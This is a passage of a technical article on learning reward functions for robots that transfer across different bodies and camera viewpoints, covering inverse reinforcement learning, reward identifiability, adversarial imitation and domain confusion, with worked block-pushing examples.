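# Learning rewards that transfer across robot bodies and camera viewpoints

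## What it means for a reward to transfer to another body or camera

In robotics, a learned reward is a function trained on data to score states or videos by how well they fulfil a task. A robot in training adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. The data are often videos of a person or robot demonstrating the task, so the function can come to depend on the demonstrator's body or the camera angle as well as on the task. A reward transfers if it still guides a robot correctly after the body or camera changes.

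*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a small simulated task in which agents push three blocks into a coloured zone at the top of a flat workspace. The agents differ in their embodiment, meaning the body that performs the task, including its shape, joints, gripper, speed and dynamics. They include a long stick, a short stick and a round gripper with two movable arms. All of them can drive forwards or backwards and turn, and the gripper can also open and close its arms. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks in one pass, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time, so their demonstrations are longer. The average length is 48.0 for the long stick, 81.7 for the short stick and 110.8 for the gripper. The true reward is the fraction of the blocks inside the zone at the end, whichever body moved them and however long it took.

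### Rewards, and how to recover them from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at one moment. For the blocks it is sixteen numbers: the agent's position and heading, then each block's position, its distance from the agent and its distance from the zone. An action is what the agent does next, here a push and a twist, plus a finger command for the gripper. The dynamics determine which state follows. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward r assigns a number to what happens. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the block experiments the policy takes the sixteen numbers as input, but the learned reward is computed from a camera image, so the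 body's appearance affects the reward.

Someone has to specify the reward r, which takes one line of code in a simulator that tracks every block but is much harder on a real table with only a camera. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this as the problem of extracting the reward that an optimal agent is maximising. The problem has no unique answer, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

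Adversarial imitation is a popular shortcut. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a policy against a discriminator D(s, a), a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the policy rather than the expert. Each round of training runs the policy to collect new trajectories, updates the discriminator to better distinguish them from the expert's, and then updates the policy by reinforcement learning with −log D(s, a) as the reward. Behaviour that looks like the expert's (D = 0.1, say) gets a reward of 2.3, and behaviour that is obviously the learner's own (D = 0.99) gets 0.01. Ho and Ermon showed that with an ideal discriminator, this drives the policy's distribution of states and actions towards the expert's. On simulated walking and similar control problems, the method almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance.

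The discriminator is a poor reward to transfer, though. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the policy has matched the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then constant, so a new robot can learn nothing from it.

The problem starts earlier when the bodies differ. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, warned that when expert and learner act in different environments, the discriminator quickly learns to classify them by the differences between those environments. Suppose the long stick gives the demonstrations and the gripper is the target robot, which will train on the learned reward. The discriminator can identify the learner from its round body alone. Its output D stays near 0.99 wherever the blocks are, so good and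 bad moves both get a reward of about 0.01.

### Why copying the movements fails

To imitate a demonstrator directly, without using a reward, a robot needs a mapping, possibly a partial one, between the demonstrator's body and its own. In *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) describe this requirement and call finding the mapping the correspondence problem. *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* defines it formally, using one relation that pairs the two agents' states and another that pairs sequences of their actions. These relations form a correspondence if agents that start in paired states and carry out paired sequences always end in paired states. If two arms have different numbers of joints, no simple one-to-one pairing of actions exists, and one action may have to correspond to several.

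In the block task, for example, if the short stick replays the long stick's single sweep, the outer blocks stay where they were. To match the sweep, the short stick needs something more like three separate trips. The gripper's finger command has no equivalent on either stick.

Whether a match is good depends on how one measures error, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn leave that choice to the observer. If the measure compares only actions, a good match is mimicry. If it compares only end results, any actions that reach the same result are a good match. The true reward in the block task depends only on the end result.

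The main reason to expect a reward to transfer where a policy cannot is that a reward can depend only on the state of the objects, while a policy outputs commands to particular motors. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) considers an ideal encoder, a network that maps a human's view and a robot's view of the same object in the same pose to the same internal description. A single deterministic network that turns this description into actions must output the same actions for both. If the human and robot move in very different ways, those actions will be wrong for at least one of them, so the paper gives each embodiment its own action layers. A reward computed from the same description doesn't have this problem, because two bodies facing the same arrangement of blocks should get the same score even if their next moves differ.

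The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is a fair description of the right reward, but a reward recovered from demonstrations may transfer less well, for a reason that Fu and colleagues worked out. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the state that follows s, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Demonstrations from an optimal agent therefore cannot be used to tell whether the extra term is there. If the reward is written as a function of state and action, this term depends on where the action leads, and so on the demonstrator's dynamics. For the long stick, driving forwards from behind the middle block puts all three blocks in the zone, and a reward of this sort can end up rewarding the drive itself. It would then give the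 gripper the same reward for the same command, even though the gripper moves only one block.

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They proved that a learned reward is disentangled if both it and the true reward depend only on the state, it produces optimal behaviour in training, and the dynamics meet a technical condition. Their theorem varies only the dynamics and keeps the states and actions fixed, but a new body also changes the available actions and, when the state is an image, what appears in that image. A reward that depends only on the state could still be high because a long bar appears near the top edge of the image.

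### Marginal matching, conditional matching and ranking

Most methods use a network to reduce the image to a short list of numbers, called features, and then compute the reward from those. A domain is one combination of embodiment, camera and scene. Researchers want the features to be alike across domains, though "alike" can mean several things.

Marginal matching makes the overall distribution of features the same in two domains. Stadie and colleagues wrote this as a constraint that the features carry zero mutual information about the domain label, so no classifier can use them to do better than chance at telling which domain an image came from. Conditional matching makes the distribution of features the same at each level of task progress, meaning how much of the task is done, regardless of who is doing it. The ideal encoder above is a strict version of this, with one description for each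 object pose. Ranking requires that, on every body, outcomes with more progress get a higher final score than outcomes with less.

An invented example shows how much these criteria differ. Suppose half the frames in the long stick's videos show no blocks in the zone and half show all three, because the blocks arrive together. The gripper's frames divide evenly between zero, one, two and three blocks. A reward that counts the blocks in the zone is ideal here, since it matches conditionally and ranks correctly. Yet its marginal distributions differ, because a score of 1 makes up a quarter of the gripper's frames and none of the stick's. A method that forced the marginals to agree would have to make this reward worse.

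| What the reward computes | Marginal matching | Conditional matching | Same order on every body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks in the zone | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same constant for every image | Yes | Yes | No, everything ties |
| Number of blocks, plus a bonus if the long stick is in view | No | No | Yes |
| Low then high for the stick, high then low for the gripper | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the distributions agree perfectly, yet the gripper earns more for leaving the blocks alone, which is a concern for anyone who relies on marginal matching. The row with the bonus shows leakage, which is the dependence of a learned reward on the body or camera when task progress is held fixed. This leak doesn't change the best policy for either body in episodes of fixed length, because the gripper never receives the bonus and the stick receives it at every step whatever it does. The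 leak would matter to someone who used the scores to compare a stick with a gripper.

A transferred reward must at least rank outcomes correctly, but that is not always enough, because the spacing of the scores can also affect what the robot chooses. For example, a reward that gives 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for zero, one, two and three blocks ranks the outcomes correctly. But if the gripper can choose between a certain two blocks and an even chance of three or none, the expected rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, so it gambles. Under the true reward they are 0.67 and 0.5, so the certain two blocks are the better choice.

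A reward model's average error can get slightly worse even as it gets better at ordering moments in a task. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted a pretrained reward model that estimates task progress, and measured both the size of its errors and how well its predictions followed the true order in time. On a simulated cube-stacking task with familiar camera angles, a model fine-tuned on ordinary images had an average error of 0.140 from one camera and 0.145 when its predictions were averaged over two, while its ordering score improved from 0.711 to 0.726. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they are reason enough to report both measures.

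### A new body is a different problem from a new camera

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) writes a camera image as o = h(s, c), where s is the physical state, c is the camera's parameters, and h is the process that produces the image. Moving the camera changes c but not s, so task progress stays the same. The right next action also stays the same when expressed relative to the robot's base rather than the camera.

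This makes it possible to test a reward model by recording one run from two cameras. Any difference in score comes either from the model or from something one camera could not see. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test in the ManiSkill robot simulator, comparing a new method, DiTaR, with an existing reward model, ReWiND. Switching to a second camera changed ReWiND's rewards by 18.5% in aggregate and DiTaR's by 3.2%. A small change is good only if the reward also tracks progress, since a constant reward would change by 0%.

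A camera's position affects what it can see as well as how things look. Tu and colleagues give the example of a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it, which can look nearly the same from the front, though only one completes the task. Telling the model where the camera is helps it interpret the image, but only another view can supply the missing evidence. The block task avoids this problem because its camera looks straight down on the whole workspace. If that camera were at table height, the long stick could hide all three blocks, and then no reward computed from the single image could be right every time.

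A new body changes s itself, along with the available actions and what the robot can achieve with them. In their survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) describe the objective as fixed while the robot's shape, sensing, dynamics and action mapping all change, so the outcome in the environment is what must be preserved. They also judge that current approaches still struggle when the target robot differs greatly from those in the training data.

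The two-camera test has no equivalent for bodies, because different bodies can pass through different states. Halfway through the long stick's sweep, three blocks are sliding along side by side, a state that a gripper carrying one block at a time never reaches. To match frames between the two videos, somebody has to decide what counts as equal progress. Elapsed time doesn't work as the measure, because by step 48 the average long-stick demonstration is over and the average gripper demonstration is less than half done. A reward that compared the videos moment by moment would penalize the gripper for taking longer, which is why Zakka and colleagues avoided rewards indexed by time.

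The distinction also helps in reading claims of transfer. Stadie and colleagues called their setting third-person imitation, but in two of their three tasks the change was a camera angle of about 40 degrees, and in the third it was the colour of a pendulum's pole. These changes don't alter what the agent can do, so success on these tasks is evidence of transfer across appearances, but little evidence about whether a gripper could learn from a stick.

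### From demonstrations to a tested reward

Building a reward that transfers starts with choosing the demonstrations. If every video shows the long stick, nothing in the data separates "the blocks are in the zone" from "the blocks arrived together", and no later step can determine with certainty which one the reward should measure.

Then comes the method. The main families are these:

- Domain confusion trains features so that a classifier cannot tell which domain a video came from.
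- Alignment by task progress, the approach of Zakka and colleagues, gives similar features to frames that show the same stage of the task on different bodies, and scores a new frame by its distance from the finished state.
- Video editing changes the picture before any learning happens, and *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (2026) describes its usual form as painting out the human and overlaying a robot.
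- Object-centric rewards use the positions, motion or relations of objects and leave the demonstrator's appearance out of the calculation.
- Same-task scoring trains a network on pairs of videos and rewards the robot when its video appears to show the same task as a human's.
- General reward models train one network on data from many robots and cameras, in the hope that a new one will fall within the range; the model that Tu and colleagues adapted, Robometer, is of this type.

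Whatever the method, the next step is to check the reward for leakage by holding task progress fixed and varying the body or the camera. This check is worth doing before any robot trains on the reward, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores and will find faulty ones too. Reward exploitation occurs when a policy raises the learned reward without making task progress. The step after the check is to test transfer itself by training a policy on a held-out embodiment, one absent from all the data used to train the reward, and counting the blocks in the zone.

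## Choosing demonstrations that can single out the task

More videos of the long stick will not show which reward the stick was maximising. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Demonstrations with another body, from another camera, or of a run that goes wrong may help more. Choosing between these requires knowing which reward functions a demonstration fails to rule out.

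### Many rewards, one behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward in every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as differences of units, like dollars and cents. A reward that is constant everywhere is a harder case because it makes all behaviour optimal. No demonstration can rule it out, so the learner has to exclude it by assumption. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability. They use experimental unidentifiability for two rewards that both explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. This second kind damages transfer, but further demonstrations from the right environments can remove it.

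Potential-based shaping is a well-understood source of reward ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward, where Φ gives each state a number called its potential. Fu and colleagues warned that demonstrations cannot reveal this added term. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. They cancel because the step into a state adds γ times its potential, while the step out subtracts its potential and is discounted by one more factor of γ.

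The cancelling depends on s′ being the state the agent actually reaches, so it can fail when the reward has the demonstrator's s′ built into it. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either one the agent returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the best policy is to keep choosing a. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, the shaped reward is +1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 in A and B. The total reward for each loop is unchanged, so demonstrations fit both rewards equally well. But if another robot's two commands are swapped, so that a leads to B, the shaped reward for a is still +1. A robot trained on it would keep returning to B, for a true reward of −1 per loop.

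Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much information is missing. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, one that earns a bonus for varying its actions and so picks each action with a probability that rises with its long-run value. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, perfect knowledge of the policy therefore gives 300 of the 400 numbers needed. The other n are free: for any function v of the state, the reward

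r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

reproduces the policy π exactly. Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the sum runs over all s′, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The function v is the agent's value function, meaning the total it expects to earn from each state onwards. Behaviour alone cannot separate what a state pays now from what it leads to later.

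### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues' remedy was to stop the reward from depending on the action. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the discriminator of adversarial imitation but gives it a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

D is now the probability that a step came from the expert, and π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the program supplies. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in ordinary adversarial imitation, but f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it is not constant. f would still transfer badly as a reward, because it scores each action by how good it was under the demonstrator's dynamics. The method therefore splits f into g and h, uses h to account for the shaping, and transfers only g to the new robot.

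If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant. The proof also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. The three-state example fails this condition because the agent alternates between S and the other two states, A and B. Adding 5 to the reward in S and subtracting 5 in A and B leaves every loop's total unchanged, so no demonstration there can rule out the altered reward. A new robot that can stand still would stay in S forever under that reward. The problem disappears if the demonstrator can stay put in any state. Cao and colleagues found that the original wording leaves the role of the actions unclear, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. For random dynamics, their corrected version also requires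 as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments on random problems with 16 states and four actions, the state-only reward gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a reward that could also use the action did little better than acting at random. In their maze experiment, the way round the wall moved from the left to the right, and state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could use the action encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked.

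Fu and colleagues tested transfer to a changed body by learning a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running, then shrinking and disabling its two front legs. A policy trained on the learned reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and reusing the policy of an imitation learner gave −58.8. The learned reward therefore transferred better than the policy, but fell well short of the true reward. This change was easier than replacing a stick with a gripper, since the damaged ant kept the same states and motor commands and no camera was involved.

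Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On the half-cheetah, a running task with no transfer, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, while the unrestricted version scored 1839.8. A state-only reward cannot express a preference about the actions themselves, such as using little force.

### What demonstrations under other dynamics add

A researcher can collect demonstrations from several experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics, instead of restricting the reward. A wrong reward then fits the demonstrations only if it is a shaped version of the true one in every environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can happen with two environments, when one potential in the first and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if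 only trivial potentials satisfy this condition, two experts determine the reward up to a constant. Experts with different discount factors can also be enough.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a computable test. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. Its 2n columns correspond to the two unknown value functions, and the rank is one less than 2n because behaviour never reveals the constant. On a grid of 100 squares, two environments passed the test when they differed only in how often the agent slipped,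 20% of moves in one and 40% in the other.

The number of environments needed depends on how much control the experimenter has over them. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The experimenter has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst, then offers gambles between those two to place every other state on the scale. No robotics lab can impose arbitrary dynamics, but Amin and Singh also proved that when environments come from a fixed set, an environment never adds more information as others accumulate, and greedily picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

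They also tried this on mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. The best single-maze method still had a worst-case error above 5. They illustrate why with an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that x is far and y is near distinguishes the two explanations.

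Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can make the reward fully identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of what the agent does. The identity of the robot's body and the position of a fixed camera are plausible examples, since neither changes during an episode. If they count as part of the state, no set of optimal demonstrations can rule out a bonus for having the long stick in view.

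Worse, a network that can recognise the body in the image could fit one reward to the stick's videos and another to the gripper's, so each reward would again be learned from a single set of dynamics. The theorems assume that all the experts share one reward, and with image input the training method has to enforce this.

A reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also proved that two experts are enough for transfer to a third environment if observing an expert there would not narrow the reward further. They tested this on a grid where a random wind, an exogenous variable, pushed the agent. Demonstrations from four experts under different wind patterns did not fully identify the reward, but the reward learned from them produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. Adding more experts made no difference.

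All these results require every environment to have the same states and actions, and the dynamics to be known or estimated. Two sticks of different lengths roughly meet these conditions, but a gripper doesn't because it adds a finger command. The theory can still guide the choice of demonstrations for a change that large, but its guarantees don't apply.

### Two goals that one sweep cannot separate

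A made-up version of the block task shows what demonstrations from a different body add. Suppose one candidate reward is the fraction of the blocks in the zone at each step, and the other is 1 whenever the agent's body is in the zone and 0 otherwise. Episodes last six steps, γ is 1, and the shortest path into the zone runs through the blocks.

| Trajectory | Blocks in the zone, steps 1 to 6 | Total | Body in the zone, steps 1 to 6 | Total |
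|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long stick sweeps once | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 2. Slightly shorter, slower stick sweeps once | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 3. Gripper fetches all three blocks | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 4. Gripper stays after two blocks | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2.67 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 5. Gripper stays after one block | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

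The two rewards agree at every step of trajectory 1, so any mixture of them, with weight w on the blocks and 1 − w on the body, agrees with both. Trajectory 2 adds a second body, but the rewards agree there too, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

The two goals favor different behavior because the gripper has to leave the zone to fetch the next block. Trajectory 3 earns the most under the pure block reward, while trajectory 5, in which the gripper stays put after one delivery, earns the most under the pure body reward. A mixture with w = 0.7 is mostly the block reward, but trajectories 3, 4 and 5 then earn 3.00, 3.07 and 2.67, so a gripper trained on it leaves the last block outside. The gripper delivers every block only if w is above 0.75.

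Training a gripper on the sticks' reward therefore tests which goal the reward captured, as well as whether it tolerates an unfamiliar body. Another sweeping stick would pass the test for any w, but the gripper's success would show only that w exceeds 0.75. A slower gripper that needed two steps outside for each block, in a nine-step episode, would succeed only if w exceeded about 0.86.

The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. If an expert gripper performs trajectory 3, that demonstration rules out every mixture below 0.75, which no number of demonstrations by sweeping sticks could do. A new body helps here if it moves through the task differently, even if it looks similar. The short stick looks like the long one, but when it moves blocks one at a time, its demonstrations distinguish the goals as the gripper's do.

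Small differences between bodies help in principle, for instance if the slightly shorter stick sometimes drops a block and goes back for it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows why they help little when the number of demonstrations is limited. Its example has two states and a true reward of 1 in state 1. Under the first dynamics, actions have no effect. Under the second, one action in state 0 makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there. The pair passes the rank test however small this effect is, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward. But when the effect is small, both experts also look almost optimal under the exact opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, a policy trained on that opposite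 reward keeps leaving it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail rank test with principal angles, which measure how much the shaping terms of two environments overlap. One angle is always zero, because the shaping terms of both environments include constants. The larger the second-smallest angle, the more error the data can contain before the transfer guarantee fails. With one expert, they could guarantee transfer only to environments with slightly different dynamics.

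### What the cameras have to show

Two goals can lead to different behaviour that looks the same from a particular camera viewpoint. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) studies a learner that picks one viewpoint for each demonstration. The learner uses feature matching, which means adjusting its policy until its behaviour looks like the expert's from every viewpoint.

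A learner that matches the expert's averages in every camera view earns the same total reward as the expert if the reward is a weighted sum of underlying features, each camera reports weighted sums of those same features, and the cameras together determine all the features. Small mismatches matter more when some combination of features barely affects what the cameras report, because a large error in that combination then produces only a small mismatch in the views.

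The guarantee fails when the reward is not a weighted sum. In Klein and colleagues' counterexample, the reward is 1 only if two features are both present, and each camera shows one of them. Going left leads to both features half the time and to neither half the time. Going right always leads to exactly one feature, and each is equally likely. Under either policy, each camera shows its feature half the time. A learner that goes right therefore matches the expert in each view but earns no reward, while the expert, who goes left, averages 0.5.

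Robot tasks often have this form, such as placing a cup upright on a mat. A side camera might show only whether the cup is upright, and an overhead camera only whether it is on the mat. Matching each view separately would then accept a robot that does only one or the other. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues require features that interact in the reward to appear together in at least one view. Recording with both cameras at once and giving the reward both images from the same moment should serve the same purpose. Their learner could not do this because it received each demonstration from only one side.

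Choosing cameras automatically proved harder than the theory suggests. On small grids with many near-duplicate views, strategies designed to pick informative views beat random choice for the first two thirds of the demonstrations. With neural networks, the results were mixed. A strategy that favoured dissimilar views did best on a simulated two-jointed arm when five of its six views were identical and useless, because the one good view stood out. On the same arm, it did worst when most of the views were informative, and Klein and colleagues suspect that this was because the useless view stood out instead.

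### Choosing bodies, cameras and failures

One can start by listing goals that fit the existing videos equally well, then looking for a demonstration that would fit only some of them. This does not always require a new body. The long stick could back out of the zone after its sweep while the camera keeps filming, which would give frames with all the blocks inside the zone and the stick outside. Placing the blocks away from the direct route would also help, since only an agent whose goal involves the blocks would make the detour. But the detour would not help a method that learns only from final frames, because the stick and blocks would still end up together.

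*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) automates this choice for a fixed set of dynamics. The algorithm requests demonstrations under each of the dynamics until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then requests them under whichever dynamics would reveal most about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations the baselines needed. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which suits a choice between "blocks in the zone" and "body in the zone" but not a reward learned directly from images. Villin and colleagues had in mind cheap changes, such as an object's mass, friction or starting position. Building another gripper costs far more, so it makes sense to try all the cheap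 changes first.

The most important camera view is one that shows every part of the success condition at once. Extra angles are worth adding when they reveal something the existing ones miss, such as the gap behind a block. They may also make the reward independent of camera angle, but they cannot distinguish two goals that coincide throughout the demonstrated behaviour.

Videos of failures can help distinguish between possible goals without new hardware. A video of the long stick driving into the zone and leaving the blocks behind, labelled as a failure, directly contradicts the body reward. Failures also cover states that experts avoid. Villin and colleagues note that demonstrations provide no information about rewards in states the agent cannot reach, and a finite set of videos provides almost as little about states that no expert visits. The label is essential because a method that treats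 every video as expert behaviour would learn to imitate the failure.

Finally, some preferences depend on the body, and a shared reward should not average them away. If a human demonstrator moves slowly because of tired arms, a reward learned from the videos may count slowness as part of the task. A limit on motor speed also depends on the body. When a stick turns about its centre at 2 radians per second, its tip moves at 40 cm per second if the stick is 40 cm long, but at 10 cm per second if it is 10 cm long. A single limit on turning speed would therefore be too loose for the long stick or needlessly strict for the short one. Such a limit is usually better stated at the point of contact, as the force or speed that the object or a bystander can tolerate, because that is the same whichever robot is touching them. Limits that protect the robot's own joints and motors belong in a separate term,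 which an engineer sets for each body.

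## Training features that hide which body is on screen

Even with well-chosen demonstrations, a discriminator can recognise the learner by its body alone. Domain confusion is meant to remove this shortcut by changing the features until a second classifier can no longer identify the domain from them. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) contrasts this feature learning with domain mapping, which translates the demonstrator's behaviour into the learner's domain.

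### Third-person imitation, step by step

Stadie and colleagues built their reward from three networks. A feature extractor turns each 50×50-pixel image into a feature vector σ. An expert classifier estimates how likely the features are to show expert behaviour. A domain classifier estimates from the same features whether they came from the demonstrator's domain or the learner's. All three networks are tiny by current standards, and the extractor has two convolutional layers with five filters each.

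One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the learner's current policy, film it, and mix the frames with videos from the demonstrator's domain.
2. Take pairs of frames four steps apart, oₜ and oₜ₊₄, and compute their features.
3. Give both feature vectors to the expert classifier, and only the first to the domain classifier.
4. Update all three networks on the loss below.
5. Run the policy again, reward each step with the expert classifier's output, and improve the policy with trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

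The loss is

L = CE(Expert(σₜ, σₜ₊₄), c) + λ · CE(Domain(G(σₜ)), d).

Here c labels whether the video shows an expert, and d labels the video's domain. The cross-entropy CE is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and λ is the weight on the domain term.

G is the gradient reversal step, which Stadie and colleagues took from computer vision. When the network computes its outputs, G passes the features on unchanged. When training computes how each weight should change, G flips the sign of the gradient coming from the domain classifier. As a result, the feature extractor learns to make the domain harder to identify while the classifier learns to identify it.

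Suppose one weight in the extractor responds to both the blocks and the body, so that raising it would lower the expert loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would raise the weight. With the domain term reversed and scaled by λ, the net upward push on the weight is 0.3 − 0.5λ. At λ = 0.1 the weight still rises, and the features keep some information about the body. At λ = 1 it falls, and the features lose information about the blocks as well as the body. Features that help predict only one of the two labels are easy to handle, but whether training strengthens or weakens a feature that helps predict both depends on λ.

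The expert classifier needs two frames because a single image is often not enough to judge behaviour. A point far from its target may have a bad policy, or it may just have started far away. A second frame, taken four steps later, shows whether it has moved closer.

Training needs failures as well as successes from the demonstrator's domain. With successes alone, every expert frame would come from the demonstrator's domain and every non-expert frame from the learner's, so c and d would be the same label. If both classifiers also took the same input, they would learn the same function, and at λ = 1 their effects on the extractor would cancel exactly. Failed runs in the demonstrator's domain solve much of this problem because they show the same body from the same camera as the successes, so the expert classifier has to use the behaviour to tell them apart.

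Some overlap between the domain and the expert label remains, because the learner's videos are always labeled non-expert. If half the frames are the learner's and the demonstrator's half is split evenly between successes and failures, the domain still provides 0.31 bits of information about the expert label. With no failures, it would provide 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label. The learner's frames also keep their non-expert label after the learner has become good at the task.

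### Three simulated tasks

In the first task a point moves to a target, and in the second a two-jointed arm reaches for one. In both, the camera angle changes by 40 degrees and the target changes colour. In the arm task, moving the camera also turns a mostly grey background roughly 30% black. The body changes slightly as well, because the arm's segments change length, but it keeps its two joints. The third task is to balance the pendulum with the recoloured pole.

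Stadie and colleagues' policies performed reasonably well on all three, averaged over five runs. Training was unstable early on because domain confusion disrupted the learned reward, but it later stabilized. Learners that imitated demonstrations from their own domain did better, though third-person imitation was competitive. A policy trained on first-person data and then moved to the other domain failed badly.

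Domain confusion was essential for strong performance on every task. The second frame helped only marginally, and no single gap between frames was best on every task. If the gap was too short, the agent's actions barely changed the image, and if it was too long, the agent did worse than one trained on single frames. Setting λ too low slowed learning and left domain information in the features, while setting it too high destroyed information so quickly that the method could not recover an accurate reward.

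Performance also depended on the angle between the cameras. As the angle grew, the final reward fell roughly linearly on the point task and varied more erratically on the arm. If the features had become independent of the viewpoint without losing information about the task, the reward should have stayed the same at every angle.

The method failed completely on the pendulum task when the camera moved. Stadie and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a target, which left the domain-independent features with too little information. In the other two tasks, the gap between the agent and a coloured target plausibly remains a useful cue when the view changes. The pendulum's main cue is the pole's direction in the image, which can change when the camera moves.

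### Why zero information is too strict

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, argue that aiming for zero mutual information is a mistake. An expert's videos show more progress than a beginner's, so any feature that measures progress also gives a clue about the domain, and a strict limit of zero forbids it. They add that third-person imitation never enforces this limit exactly, since its loss only pushes towards it with a fixed weight.

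In their toy case, each observation is two binary digits. The first is 1 in the demonstrator's domain and 0 in the learner's. The second is 1 when the agent is on target. Each side has four runs of three frames, with the demonstrator on target in 8 of its 12 frames and the learner in 2 of 12. The demonstrator therefore accounts for four-fifths of the on-target frames but only two-sevenths of the off-target ones. The reward has to depend on the second digit, but that digit isn't independent of the domain. An encoder can only keep the digit's two values distinct or merge them, so the zero limit forces it to merge them. The expert classifier then receives identical features for every frame and can't learn anything.

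The example leaves out the failed demonstrations that Stadie and colleagues used, which can change the result. Suppose that for every success, the demonstrator's side also includes three failures that never touch the target. The demonstrator is then on target in 8 of 48 frames, the same one-in-six rate as the learner, so the zero limit no longer removes the second digit. But the right number of failures depends on how good the learner is, so a mix that works at the start will be wrong once the learner improves. The conflict is also worst at the start, when the learner is furthest from the expert and most needs a useful reward.

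### Two limits and an estimator

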